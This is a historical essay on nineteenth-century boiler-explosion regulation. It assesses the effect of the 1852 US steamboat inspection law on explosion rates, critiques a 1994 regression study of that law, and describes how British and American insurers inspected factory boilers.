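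Engineers objected that the guard threatened their control of their own machinery, and called it a "humbug" and an obstacle to innovation. St Louis became a centre of the opposition, and engineers there issued a report on the guard in 1854. Bernhardt describes them as being in open rebellion by 1859, and within a few years the guard was gone.

Engineers may have resisted the guard because it exposed their mistakes, but it apparently worked badly, so they may also have been right. The episode suggests that inspectors could get a device onto hundreds of boats more easily than they could make crews rely on it, even though the inspectors had power over the licences these engineers needed to work on passenger boats.

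Because a boat could not legally sail without licensed engineers and pilots, these men could delay it by refusing to work. *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* (1866) addressed those who "wrongfully or unreasonably" refused to serve, to the hindrance of commerce.

### The *Sultana* and the law of 1871

The deadliest boiler explosion in American history happened under the 1852 system. On 27 April 1865, the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi while carrying Union soldiers home from Confederate prisons. *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, by the engineering society ASME, estimates that 1,500 to 1,900 people died, more than on the *Titanic*. The disaster received less attention than it might have because newspapers were full of the end of the Civil War and the murder of President Lincoln.

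As a passenger steamer, the *Sultana* was subject to the rules for yearly inspection and pressure testing. Her loss shows that these rules could not guarantee safety, but the number of deaths is a poor measure of how well inspectors did their job in general, because a burst boiler kills many more people on a crowded boat than on an empty one.

ASME credits the disaster with creating public demand for stronger boilers and new legislation. The main reform, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, was signed nearly six years later, on 28 February 1871. It extended the system to vessels "propelled in whole or in part by steam", whether or not they carried passengers, and removed every local inspector who lacked the qualifications it prescribed. From then on, nobody could become a local inspector without the supervising inspector's vote, which reduced the influence of the judge and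 the customs collector.

The 1871 act also required boats to carry a steam register that recorded the highest pressure reached and every time the pressure exceeded the limit. Inspectors secured the register so that the crew could not alter it. An inspector who came aboard once a year could now see how the engineer had run the boiler since the last visit, and a jury in a case like Farnham's would have had a record of the pressure.

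The other change required the fusible alloy to melt in the heat of the furnace when the water fell too low, rather than when the steam reached a precise temperature. This was far easier, because bare metal over a fire quickly becomes hundreds of degrees hotter than metal under water, so an error of six degrees in the melting point hardly matters.

Detailed rules could also become a burden as boilers changed. An article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes records frequent complaints in the 1890s about the service's "antiquated laws and arbitrary rulings". In 1892 a senator introduced a bill to correct them. Boilermakers were drawing up their own specifications during the same decade.

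### Burke and his critics

In 1966 the historian John Burke published the best-known explanation of how these laws came about. He argued that Americans of the period thought the government might help industry with patents, land and tariffs but should never restrict it. Public anger at steamboat explosions, together with pressure from people who understood the technology, gradually overcame this view and the belief that an owner's self-interest would protect passengers.

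Steamboat owners told the Treasury's investigators in 1830 that explosions were none of the government's business. Senator Daniel Webster of Massachusetts quoted a colleague as saying, "Let the Government attend to its own business." Experts recommended inspection and minimum standards in 1836, but Congress did not require a pressure test until 1852.

In *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw accepts that the steamboat laws were a remarkable departure. The 1852 board could write rules, grant licences and decide disputes decades before the railway commission of 1887, which lawyers usually treat as the first modern regulator. But he finds little support for Burke's claim that Congress had to overcome serious doubts about whether the Constitution allowed such laws. The historian David Currie found no constitutional questions raised about the steamboat bills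 in the debates of either house.

White questions whether Americans changed their view of government, and attributes the laws solely to fear of sudden and random death. Fear fits the timing of the 1838 act, which the House had refused to pass until the *Moselle* exploded, but it explains less about what the laws contained. Fear was intense in both 1838 and 1852, but only the 1852 act included a pressure test, salaried inspectors and rules for feed water. By then Congress had fourteen years' experience of the 1838 system, which did not work.

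Langlois and colleagues object that Burke tells a story of steady progress from failed markets to enlightened regulation. They dispute that markets had failed, since travel had been getting safer before 1852, and they show that business did not simply resist regulation. Eastern owners tended to oppose the new law, while western owners wanted a different inspection system and pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing let owners pass on some of the cost of training and selecting crews. It also protected owners who hired good engineers from being undercut by rivals who hired cheap ones, because both now had to use licensed men.

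This makes it harder to isolate the law's effect, because if western owners were already looking for better engineers, they might have found some without it. But an owner could not easily judge an engineer's competence, and had little chance of learning that a man had been dismissed for negligence elsewhere. The local boards could examine him under oath, and the customs collectors could pass his name to others along the river.

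## Steamboat explosions before and after 1852

To judge whether the 1852 law made steamboats safer, historians need to know how much people travelled as well as how many boilers burst. Louis Hunter, who published a history of the western steamboats in 1949, regretted having no figures for mileage or passenger numbers. Other researchers estimated them in the 1970s. In 1994 Langlois and colleagues combined updated versions of those estimates with a new list of explosions to calculate an explosion rate for every year from 1825 to 1860.

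### Counting explosions and travel

David Denault, one of the three authors, had compiled the figures for his doctoral dissertation. Earlier historians took their counts of explosions from newspapers and government reports. Denault corrected and extended these counts using two directories, one of American merchant steamers lost between 1790 and 1868 and one of western river steamboats. He also updated estimates by Erik Haites, James Mak and Gary Walton of the fleet's tonnage and the miles travelled by passengers and crew.

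The study reports explosion rates per million person-miles, not counts, but multiplying each rate by that year's person-miles gives almost exactly a whole number. The table below adds up these numbers and averages the yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions | Person-miles (millions) | Average explosion rate | Average death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 32 | 598 | 0.0539 | 0.390 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 2,991 | 0.0195 | 0.208 |
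| 1839–52 | 151 | 16,871 | 0.0093 | 0.088 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 20,752 | 0.0023 | 0.028 |

The averages give each year equal weight, so they differ slightly from a period's total explosions divided by its total travel. At the death rate for 1839 to 1852, someone who travelled 1,000 miles had about one chance in 11,000 of dying in a boiler explosion. In the eight years after the new law took effect on 1 January 1853, the chance was about one in 36,000.

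The travel figures printed for 1830 repeat those for 1828, which looks like a misprint. The published rates for 1830 seem to be based on the right number, because they fit 15 explosions, 171 deaths and about 149 million person-miles, and that mileage falls between the totals for 1829 and 1831.

The list of explosions is harder to check. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce quoted a western publication that counted 4 explosions among 41 steamboat accidents on the western waters in 1839. Denault's figures imply 7 explosions for that year. Since the two sources differ this much over a single year, both may have missed some explosions.

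Unrecorded explosions would distort the comparison only if their share of all explosions changed around 1852. That share probably fell, because the new inspectors had to report accidents every year. More complete records would have made the period after the law look worse, so they can't explain the improvement.

Errors in the travel estimates are also unlikely to explain the drop. The explosion rate fell by 72 percent between 1852 and 1853, while estimated travel grew by only 13 percent. Even if travel had not grown, the rate would have fallen by more than two thirds.

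### Sudden drops and level years

Langlois and colleagues conclude that the western rivers saw "steadily increasing boiler safety" from the beginning, and that the 1852 law added to progress already under way. The explosion rate did fall over the long term, but most of the fall came in a few sudden drops, separated by long stretches when the rate was level or even rising.

The rate fell quickly in the late 1820s, but the figures for that decade are erratic because there were only two to five explosions a year. It then rose from 0.011 in 1831 to 0.024 in 1838, dropped to 0.010 in 1839, and fluctuated around that level for the next thirteen years. A trend line fitted to the logarithms of the rates from 1839 to 1852 falls by about 2 percent a year, but the yearly figures vary so much that a flat line fits almost as well.

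Even that small decline may be partly due to how the rate is calculated. Carrying more passengers does not make a boiler less likely to burst, but it adds person-miles and so lowers the rate. Person-miles per ton of steamboat rose by nearly half between 1839 and 1852.

Dividing explosions by the tonnage of the fleet avoids this problem. There were 10.0 explosions a year per 100,000 tons from 1839 to 1845, 9.5 from 1846 to 1852, and 3.0 from 1853 to 1860.

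Tonnage is also an imperfect measure, because boats were running faster and on more days of the year, so each boiler was probably working longer. A level rate per ton could hide some improvement per hour of use. Hours under steam would be the best measure, but nobody has estimated them for the whole fleet. Still, both available measures show little progress in the 1840s and a large drop after 1852.

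### The regression

The paper used regression, which finds the formula that best fits a set of figures, to separate the law's effect from the longer trend. The formula predicted the logarithm of the explosion rate from the year, the average age of the fleet, the crowding of the boats and a dummy variable for the law. The dummy variable was zero through 1852 and one from 1853.

The estimated coefficient on the dummy was −1.049. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the rate, this multiplies the rate by *e* to the power −1.049, or 0.35. Explosions per person-mile were thus about 65 percent lower under the law than the other variables would predict, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34 to 81 percent. The estimated drop in deaths was larger, at 83 percent, but the formula fitted deaths much less well.

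The same regression puts the underlying improvement at about 16 percent a year, far more than the 2 percent in the raw figures for 1839 to 1852, because it holds the boats' age and crowding constant. According to the regression, growing crowds pushed the explosion rate up and cancelled much of the progress. That may be right, but the estimate of steady improvement then depends on how well crowding was measured and modelled.

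A similar dummy variable for the 1838 law was never statistically significant, and the paper's tables omit it, so readers can't tell whether the estimated effect was close to zero or too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The drop in 1839, the first full year under that law, was large and lasting. In 1840 the Senate committee thought the act had "undoubtedly contributed, in some degree, to the public security", though it also said accidents had killed about 200 people in the previous year, more than the average.

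It is hard to see how the 1838 law could have halved the rate. Its inspectors often did little, and the threat of prison was weak. The Commissioner of Patents found only eighteen federal prosecutions in the law's first ten years (Mashaw 2008). Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties cancelled or reduced. Perhaps the *Moselle* disaster frightened crews into taking more care, or perhaps 1838 was an unusually bad year and the improvement had begun earlier.

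If explosions could also halve in a single year for reasons that had little to do with inspection, the timing of the drop in 1853 is weaker evidence that the 1852 law worked. The case for that law is still better than the case for the earlier one, because the drop was larger and the new inspectors had real powers.

### How many explosions the law may have prevented

The paper also projects the pre-law pattern into the years after the law. Multiplying the projected rates by person-miles gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, while the actual rates printed beside them give about 48. (The paper's main table gives 47, because the two tables disagree about 1854 and 1856.) The difference of about 83 explosions would be about 1,000 lives, at the average for those years of roughly 12 deaths per explosion.

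This estimate depends heavily on how fast steamboats would have become safer without the law. The projected rate falls by 61 percent between 1853 and 1860, or about 12 percent a year, but no comparable decline had occurred in the 1840s. If the rate had instead stayed at its 1839–52 average, there would have been about 190 explosions, and the number avoided would be closer to 145.

The choice of projection also affects whether the benefit appears to have lasted. The actual rate was 77 percent below the paper's falling projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860, as if the law had brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. With a level projection, the benefit was about as large in 1860 as in 1853. The figures stop just before the Civil War, too early to show which projection is right.

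### How well the result holds up

The simplest evidence for a change is that the explosion rate was lower in each of the eight years after the law took effect than in any earlier year on record. The highest rate in those eight years was 0.0043, in 1854, and the lowest before them was 0.0052, in 1846.

The study tested for a change at other dates by moving the dummy variable. Dummies for 1848 and 1850 were not significant, but those for 1854 and 1856 were, with estimated drops of about 47 and 45 percent. Both later dummies cover years in which the law was already in force, so these results do not show that the change came after 1852. They do show that a regression on so few years can give a significant result for the wrong date. The regression with the 1852 dummy fitted best, explaining 88 percent of the variation, compared with 76 to 79 percent for the others.

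The authors also used a Chow test, which compares one formula for the whole period with separate formulas for the years before and after a chosen date. If the separate formulas fit much better, something probably changed. The test statistic is

*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]

Here *S* (7.936 in the study) is the squared error left by the single formula, *S*₁ (4.61) and *S*₂ (0.50) are the errors left by the two separate ones, *k* (4) is the number of coefficients in each formula and *n* (36) is the number of years. These values give an *F* of about 3.9. The study gives 5.31 because it subtracts *S*₂ from *S*₁ in one place where it should add it. The corrected figure is still above the study's significance threshold of 2.71.

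The separate formula for the later years is much less reliable than this result suggests. It estimates four coefficients from only nine years, one of which, 1852, came before the law took effect. The coefficient for crowding changes from 0.4 in the earlier period to −15.0 in the later one, which would mean that crowding had begun to protect strongly against explosions, and the coefficient for the fleet's age rises from 0.7 to 10.9. No plausible change in steamboats would produce these figures, so they probably reflect chance patterns in a short series.

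The paper is marked as a first draft, which may explain the sign error and the conflicting tables. None of these errors reverses its main finding that explosions became much rarer around the start of 1853. It is still unclear how much of that change was due to the law.

### Pumps, gauges and owners

Three improvements reached the western rivers shortly before the 1852 law: doctor pumps that worked while a boat was docked, glass water gauges, and boiler heads (the round ends) made of wrought iron instead of the more brittle cast iron. The pumps were probably the most important.

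If this equipment caused most of the fall, the explosion rate should have come down gradually as owners fitted it. There is some sign of this, since the average rate fell by a quarter, from 0.0100 in 1845 to 1848 to 0.0075 in 1849 to 1852. But the rate then dropped by nearly three quarters in one year and stopped improving, and in 1860 it was the same as in 1853. New equipment would have had to reach a large part of the fleet in a single winter to produce this pattern.

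The law could have caused such a rush, since it required a reliable water supply and proper gauges. An owner who had put off buying a doctor pump now needed one, or an equivalent, to carry passengers. In August 1853 the supervising inspectors went further and specified a double-acting pump with a stroke of at least six inches, according to their minutes as indexed by Bernhardt. Patents for steam gauges also rose from almost none before 1850 to about thirty in the next ten years. Some of the benefit of better equipment was therefore due to the law, though many owners would eventually have bought the equipment anyway.

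Knowing where each explosion happened could help separate the effect of the pumps from that of pressure tests. A doctor pump mainly prevented explosions at landings, while a pressure test should have prevented explosions of weak boilers anywhere on the river. If explosions at landings fell much more than the rest, the pumps would be the main reason for the decline. The 1994 study did not make this comparison, but newspaper accounts usually described where the boat was, so a historian with Denault's list could probably attempt it.

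Langlois and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how many people owned each boat. An owner with a large share in a boat gains more from training and supervising its crew than one of many partners does. The proportion of boats with a single owner rose from 17 percent in 1840 to 27 percent in 1860, while the proportion with five or more owners fell from 32 to 14 percent.

The timing of changes in ownership does not fit the decline in explosions well. Between 1830 and 1840, when the explosion rate fell sharply, ownership became more divided, and the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 percent. Ownership became more concentrated in the 1840s and 1850s, but there are no figures between 1840 and 1860, so nobody can tell whether this happened before or after the law. A gradual change in ownership also would not easily explain a sudden drop in 1853.

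### What inspectors could do in 1853

The drop came before inspectors everywhere had the equipment for the hydrostatic test. Langlois and colleagues think the law worked mainly through this test, which may be true of later years. In November 1852 the supervising inspectors had arranged for the Navy Yard in Washington to make the test pumps. The following April, Alfred Guthrie, the supervising inspector at Chicago, wrote to the Treasury that he still needed one. He complained that the lack of pumps gave operators an excuse to run boats at high pressure, and many on the western rivers were using 175 to 200 pounds per square inch. The law limited its standard boiler to 110.

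Inspectors elsewhere had the same trouble. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported in August 1853 that Charles Copeland, the chief inspector for the New York district, blamed other government officers for failing to supply proper instruments. Congress had also let inspectors give an owner an extra ninety days if a boat did not meet the rules through no fault of the owner.

Mashaw found that inspectors condemned relatively few boilers in the opening months and refused or revoked few engineers' licences. They usually warned an owner before reporting a violation, and sometimes gave a weak candidate a lower grade of licence instead of turning him away.

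If the law caused the drop in 1853, it must have worked largely by changing what owners and crews did before an inspector caught them. Owners may have repaired boilers they expected to fail. Engineers now had to renew their licences every year, so they had more to lose from a night of drinking or a blocked safety valve. One local board reported that engineers and pilots had become "sensible of the great responsibility resting upon them" and that boilers were in better order. The board was judging its own work, but a change in behaviour fits the timing of the drop better than pressure tests do.

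The tests probably mattered more over time. In 1857 the supervising inspectors wrote that buyers of new boilers required a hydrostatic test in their contracts, and that accidents from defective boilers were becoming less common. They still worried about engineers overloading safety valves, which no yearly test could prevent.

Insurers may also have helped to enforce the law. Marine underwriters had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842, according to Hunter, so they had little reason to examine boilers themselves. But they still insured boats against other losses. In 1853 the supervising inspectors reported that insurance companies much preferred inspected boats, and in one district the companies had met and resolved to favour boats equipped according to the law. The next year they reported that insurers were refusing uninspected boats.

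An owner who avoided the government inspectors could therefore lose his private insurance as well as face a fine. The 65 percent estimate includes the effects of both government inspection and the threat of losing insurance.

### Boats outside the law

The best way to isolate the 1852 law's effect would be to compare passenger boats with the freight boats and towboats that Congress left under the 1838 act. If explosions declined only on passenger boats, the 1852 law would be the likely cause.

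Langlois and colleagues give explosion rates for western steamboats as a whole, combining passenger boats with boats that the new inspectors had no power to examine. If explosions on the exempt boats did not fall, the law must have reduced explosions on passenger boats by more than the average suggests.

The inspectors' reports contain some of the information needed for a comparison. In August 1853 the supervising inspectors learned that some districts were examining boats that did not carry passengers, and told those districts to stop. In 1858 they complained that newspapers blamed them when towboats blew up, although towboats were outside their authority. In their 1860 report they described explosions on the *Ben Lewis* and the *Alfred Thomas*, and noted that nobody had inspected the *Alfred Thomas*.

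These cases show that exempt boats still exploded, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of exempt boats and some measure of how much they ran. The 1857 report listed every inspected steamer. A historian could compare that list with the explosions in Denault to see which exploded boats had passed inspection, then use shipping registers to estimate the number of uninspected boats.

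Even then, the two groups would not be perfectly comparable. By 1855 some owners of boats without passengers were asking for inspections the law did not require. If these were the more careful owners, the boats left uninspected would already have been more dangerous than average, and a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of inspection. Towboats may also have worked their boilers harder than passenger boats did.

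### Why one good year proves little

Supporters of the law declared it a success within months. *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter signed "An Engineer" and published in Scientific American in August 1853, claimed that no passenger had been killed or injured on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, and that more than 500 people had died in the same seven months of 1852. The writer had worked for the law's passage and admitted being proud of it.

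The comparison was unfair because it set passengers in 1853 against all "persons" in 1852, which would include crews. The number for 1852 also looks too high if it refers only to explosions, since Denault's figures imply 238 deaths on the western rivers that year. But 1853 was exceptional, with 5 explosions and 10 deaths by his figures, the fewest deaths in any year since 1832.

In November the supervising inspectors reported that explosions had fallen to one fifth of their earlier rate and that deaths had fallen by 75 percent. They were more careful than the letter writer about the cause, and left readers to decide whether to credit the law or "fortuitous circumstances".

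That caution was sensible, because the number of explosions had fallen sharply before without any new law. There were 13 in 1845, 6 in 1846 and 15 in 1847. An inspection law passed at the end of 1845 would have seemed to work in 1846 and then to fail in 1847.

Over short periods, death counts are even less reliable than explosion counts, because they depend heavily on how many people are near the boiler. Deaths rose from 10 in 1853 to 114 in 1854, though explosions only doubled, from five to 10. In March 1854 a flue collapse on the *Reindeer*, a western boat, killed 38 people. Two other explosions that year, on the *Kate Kearney* and the *Timour No. 2*, killed 34 people between them. The inspectors blamed the *Reindeer* collapse on the engineer's carelessness and revoked his licence, but he died before anyone could prosecute him.

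Congress had also acted after two especially deadly years, 1850 and 1852. Deaths would probably have fallen somewhat even if boilers had stayed just as dangerous, because very bad years are usually followed by more ordinary ones. This objection is weaker for explosions, because the explosion rate in 1852 was slightly below the average for the previous thirteen years.

By 1857 the inspectors could compare five years under the law with the five before it, and they declared its benefit no longer in doubt. A year later they admitted that losses had stopped falling. They attributed the setback mainly to fires, but there had been serious explosions too. Scientific American's *Inspectors of Steamboats* reported that the *Col. Crossman* blew up in February 1858 with two hundred passengers aboard, and that 25 of them were said to have died. From 1858 to 1860 the death rate from explosions was more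 than double its average for the previous five years, though still about half what it had been between 1839 and 1852.

The inspectors' claims for the later years are hard to compare with these figures because the inspectors combined several kinds of accident. In 1859 they reported that losses had been far lower than in any year since the law began. Denault's figures for that calendar year imply 137 deaths from explosions on the western rivers, the most since 1852. Both could be true if fires, collisions and sinkings fell enough to offset the explosions, or if the inspectors' reporting year left out some of the worst accidents.

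Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* seems to have confused deaths from explosions with deaths from all causes. The inspectors had claimed that deaths from all causes were unusually low, excluding those on the *Lady Elgin*, which sank in a collision on Lake Michigan, killing 300 people. The article instead reported that explosions had killed far fewer people in 1860 than in any year since the law took effect. Its own figures add up to 138 deaths from explosions, including 45 on the *H. R. W. Hill* and 13 on the *Globe* at Chicago. On the western rivers alone, explosions had killed only 10 people in 1853 and 20 in 1856.

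Boilers on passenger boats could still fail after eight years of inspection. The *Hill* was carrying steam at 120 pounds per square inch when a boiler head tore open at Baton Rouge and sent steam and scalding water over people sleeping among the cotton bales. The broken iron reportedly showed signs of an old crack.

The number of explosions in 1860 is, by itself, weak evidence of the law's effect. The projection implies about 10 explosions that year without the law, and there were 6. If the true average was 10, chance would produce 6 or fewer in about one year in eight. But chance would very rarely produce a year like 1853, when there were 5 explosions and the projection implies 22, and it is a poor explanation for eight low years in a row.

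## How insurers inspected factory boilers

In the 1850s no British law required a factory owner to have his boilers inspected. William Fairbairn, who built boilers in Manchester and often gave expert evidence at inquests, called for regular inspection in 1851 after an explosion at Stockport. At first he thought that local authorities or the government might organise it, but by 1853 he wanted owners to do it themselves. Pole's sympathetic biography, *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*, quotes him telling an inquest at Blackburn that manufacturers would find this "much more acceptable" than government interference.

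After an explosion at Rochdale killed ten people in 1854, Fairbairn began recruiting mill owners. Their association, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, formally opened in January 1855. Bartrip reports that the founders invited 635 steam users and 271 joined. A firm within 35 miles of Manchester paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler.

After each visit the inspector sent a report to the owner and filed a copy. Under the rules he could only give advice, and the owner remained responsible for the boiler. The association also advised members how to burn less coal, which gave owners a reason to let inspectors in even if they thought their boilers were safe. Fairbairn hoped the association's work would remove "any pretence for Government inspection". It therefore had its own reasons to present private inspection as a success, although it paid no dividends.

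### Would insurance make owners careless?

The association paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst, which put some owners off joining. Its committee still refused to offer insurance because it thought insurance would "induce a carelessness" that deserved punishment rather than reward. The committee was worried about moral hazard, meaning that an insured owner might spend less on cleaning, repairs and a competent attendant.

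Insurers inspected the boilers they insured. An inspector could find a corroded plate, and the company could refuse cover until the owner replaced it. Inspection worked well for faults that developed slowly, but less well against an attendant who hung bricks on the safety valve between visits. Insurers also argued that, unlike the association, they had a reason to inspect properly because they had to pay claims.

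Robert Longridge, the chief engineer who left the association for the new Steam Boiler Insurance Company (some sources say "Assurance"), put this answer into practice. He investigated explosions and inspected boilers for owners who wanted cover, according to a bookseller's description, Elton Engineering Books' *Steam Boiler Assurance Company. Chief engineer's report[s], 1859-1879*. By 1865 the company insured more than 10,000 boilers, according to Fressoz, while the association had fewer than 2,000 on its books throughout the 1860s.

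Price may have mattered as much as the promise of compensation. Fressoz reports that the company charged 20 shillings a year for each boiler, 17 for inspection and 3 for insurance. The association had started at 30 shillings for inspection alone. Fressoz does not date the company's prices, and the association may have changed its own, but in 1874 the association's income still came to about 39 shillings for each boiler it inspected.

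In 1864, after losing business to the insurers, the association began guaranteeing its inspections. If an approved boiler exploded, the association would pay up to £300 for damage to the boiler and surrounding property, except damage by fire. It described the guarantee mainly as a pledge to inspect carefully, but Bartrip calls it insurance in all but name.

There is little sign that the guarantee made members careless. In an 1879 Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *Boiler explosions resolution*, the MP Thomas Burt said that no boiler under the association's inspection had killed anyone in 25 years. The guarantee had been in force for about 15 of those years. This is weak evidence against Fairbairn's fear, because the association was small (768 members and 2,689 boilers in 1874) and its members may have been unusually careful.

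### Hartford brings the model to America

The Hartford insurer HSB followed in 1866. Its company history traces the idea to the Polytechnic Club, a group of young Hartford businessmen who had met since 1857 to discuss practical science. They thought insurance would encourage owners to have boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. The company says insurance came second to safety, which it has an obvious interest in saying, but boiler insurers did spend heavily on inspection.

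According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916), HSB had no American competitor until 1883, and the company that entered the market that year soon failed. By 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance in the United States, mostly alongside other kinds. Fitch wrote as an underwriter, someone who decides which risks to insure and at what price, so he too had an interest in presenting the trade favourably.

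### One policy, from application to renewal

Fitch gives the example of a small factory with two boilers, whose owner applied to HSB in its early years for $4,000 of cover, with $750 on each boiler and $2,500 on the machinery and buildings. HSB's report for February 1869, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, helps to show what would have happened next.

HSB first sent an inspector, who could examine the gauges, safety valve and visible seams while the boiler was working. To get inside, however, he needed the owner to put out the fire, empty the boiler and let it cool. Then he could look for scale and corrosion and tap the plates with a hammer. In one boiler that February, the hammer went through a corroded plate.

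An inspector also needed to see the outside of the shell, which was often surrounded by brick flues. Marten complained that many flues were too narrow for a man to enter. In one such boiler, nobody noticed a leak until the water had almost run out. The bottom had corroded all along the wall that supported it, in places right through the plate. Marten recommended wider flues, which wasted little heat, and loose bricks that an inspector could remove to check the seams.

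The inspector then reported any defects and said which were dangerous. In February 1869 HSB's inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of which they called dangerous. Twenty-two safety valves carried too much weight, and three of these did not work.

The owner had to make any needed repairs before the policy could begin. HSB said that it accepted only boilers in good repair. Its inspectors judged four boilers that month to be beyond repair, and the owners were replacing them.

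HSB charged a plant working at 80 pounds per square inch 1 percent of the insured sum each year, or $40 for $4,000 of cover. The rate rose with the pressure to a maximum of 1.5 percent, or $60, and no policy cost less than $30. British insurers based the premium mainly on the boiler's age, but also on its size.

These price differences probably had little effect on how owners ran their boilers. The owner in Fitch's example could save at most $20 a year by using a lower pressure, which might not make up for the lost power. The risk of being refused insurance probably gave owners a stronger reason to make repairs.

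The company's engineers returned while the policy was in force. British insurers made five visits a year, including one internal inspection, according to Fressoz. When an HSB-insured boiler in Providence was slightly damaged in February 1869, an inspector went there immediately and the company paid for the repair. At renewal, the insurer could continue the policy, ask for more repairs or refuse.

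### Where the premium went

Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of American insurers' premium income. On that basis, HSB would have spent $20 a year inspecting the two boilers in his example. The other $20 of the premium would have had to cover claims, agents' commissions and office costs. If more than one in every 200 such policies ended in a total loss each year, the company would lose money.

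Inspection made up 85 percent of what the British company charged, so customers were buying more than compensation. But such a large share also casts doubt on the insurers' argument that the risk of claims gave them a reason to inspect.

Burt told Parliament that about one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year. Bartrip says that owners often took out policies for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to obtain cheap inspection. If every explosion cost the insurer the full £100, the average claim would be

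£100 / 2,000 = £0.05, or 1 shilling per boiler per year

Even if inspection prevented every explosion, it would save the insurer only 1 shilling a year in claims on an average boiler, while the inspection cost the customer 17 shillings. A boiler would have to be at least seventeen times as likely to explode as the average one for the savings to reach 17 shillings. With £300 of cover, claims would still average only 3 shillings a year per boiler.

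Insurers therefore needed other reasons to inspect most boilers. Customers paid for the service, and a reputation for preventing explosions helped sell policies. Some boilers were also far more dangerous than average, and a company might not know which ones until it inspected them. Bartrip found that insurers sometimes skipped inspections when a policy was small. In 1879 the *Bradford Observer* suggested that an insurer who had neglected an inspection should pay for all the damage from an explosion, however small the policy.

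Larger policies gave insurers more reason to inspect. By 1913 American companies had a manual of rates, and Fitch gives a formula for the basic premium that can be written as

premium = 25*N* + *L* + 2*M* + 0.10*NM*

Here *N* is the number of boilers and *M* is the amount of cover in thousands of dollars. The $25 per boiler paid for inspection, commissions and office costs. *L* adjusted for location, because an inspector in the South or West might travel a long way to see a single boiler. The last two terms covered losses.

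For a plant with two boilers, leaving out *L*, the formula gives:

| Part of the yearly premium | $4,000 of cover | $100,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and overheads | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Expected losses | $8.80 | $220.00 |
| Total | $58.80 | $270.00 |

Losses account for only 15 percent of the premium on the small policy, the same share as in the British prices, but more than 80 percent on the large one. On the large policy, an insurer that skimped on a $50 inspection would risk far more than that in claims.

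### What the inspectors found

Fitch reprinted a table of defects from the *Locomotive*, HSB's magazine. The company's inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and called 22,077 of them dangerous. Grouped by type, they were:

| Type of defect | Found | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and sediment | 69,481 | 3,520 |
| Corrosion and grooving | 31,433 | 2,101 |
| Defective tubes, or leaks around them | 25,826 | 8,158 |
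| Faulty gauges, safety valves and blow-offs (drain valves), or no pressure gauge | 20,536 | 4,295 |
| Damaged plates, bad riveting and leaking seams | 15,611 | 1,726 |
| Defective braces and staybolts | 2,896 | 669 |
| Low water, faulty settings and other defects | 13,209 | 1,608 |
| Total | 178,992 | 22,077 |

Scale and sediment were the most common problems, but inspectors considered only about 5 percent of these cases dangerous, compared with nearly a third of tube problems. A hydrostatic test would not have revealed many of the faults, especially scale.

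HSB used this point to criticise government inspectors in 1869. It said state and city laws required only the pressure test, and that its engineers had found badly corroded boilers in places with compulsory annual inspections. The company was criticising a rival form of inspection, but Marten had also seen corroded boilers pass the test.

Fitch thought that finding and repairing dangerous defects had probably prevented some disastrous explosions. That is likely, but the table does not show how many were prevented. HSB found 26 dangerous defects in the 332 boilers it examined in February 1869. Fressoz gives a rate of about 20 explosions per 10,000 American boilers a year for 1882 to 1892. At that rate, 332 boilers would have had fewer than one explosion a year. Unless these boilers were far worse than average, most of the dangerous defects would not have caused an explosion within the year,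 even without an inspection.

Some owners would also have found the faults themselves, since a leaking tube is hard to miss and a competent attendant would eventually notice a broken gauge. Inspectors could count several defects in one boiler, and could count scale each time it built up again after cleaning. They also decided which defects to call dangerous, and their employer published the totals partly to show customers that inspection was worth paying for.

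Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 1906 and 1915 the yearly number of dangerous defects rose by 46 percent, while the total number of defects rose by 14 percent. HSB may have been insuring more boilers, its inspectors may have become stricter, or the boilers may have been getting worse. To choose between these explanations, a historian would need to know how many boilers the company inspected each year and whether it changed its definition of dangerous.

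The best way to estimate how many explosions inspection prevented would be to follow boilers with similar defects and compare the ones owners repaired with the ones they did not. Insurers' files might make this possible in a few cases, but owners who ignored a warning may also have been careless in other ways.

### What an insurer could not do

An insurer had no power to shut down a boiler. Charles Thompson, chairman of Britain's National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his company could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept using boilers that the company had refused, sometimes with disastrous results. When HSB "condemned" four boilers in 1869, it likewise had to rely on the owners to replace them.

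By the 1880s Britain had at least six boiler insurers, so an owner refused by one might have found another that was less strict. Steamboat owners could do much the same with inspectors under the 1838 act, until Congress banned the practice in 1852. Unlike the steamboat inspectors, who were paid a $5 fee, an insurer had to pay if the boiler burst. That gave it a reason to be cautious, but only a weak one when the policy was small.

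Even owners who kept their insurance often would not stop work for an internal examination. Henry Hiller of the National company told the same committee that most were reluctant to lose production. When an owner refused, the company had to cancel the policy or settle for an external examination, which could miss corrosion inside the boiler. HSB seems to have had a similar difficulty, since its inspectors examined the inside of only 84 of the 332 boilers they saw in February 1869.

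The insurer also could not make an owner carry out repairs promptly. Burt told the Commons in 1879 that six boilers under the National company's inspection had exploded in nine years, and that its inspectors had already pointed out defects in five of them. The only serious explosion came after the owner ignored an inspector's strong advice to repair the boiler. These figures came from the company's chief engineer, who had an interest in showing that his inspectors were not to blame. If they are accurate, the company's main problem was getting owners to act on its inspectors' findings.

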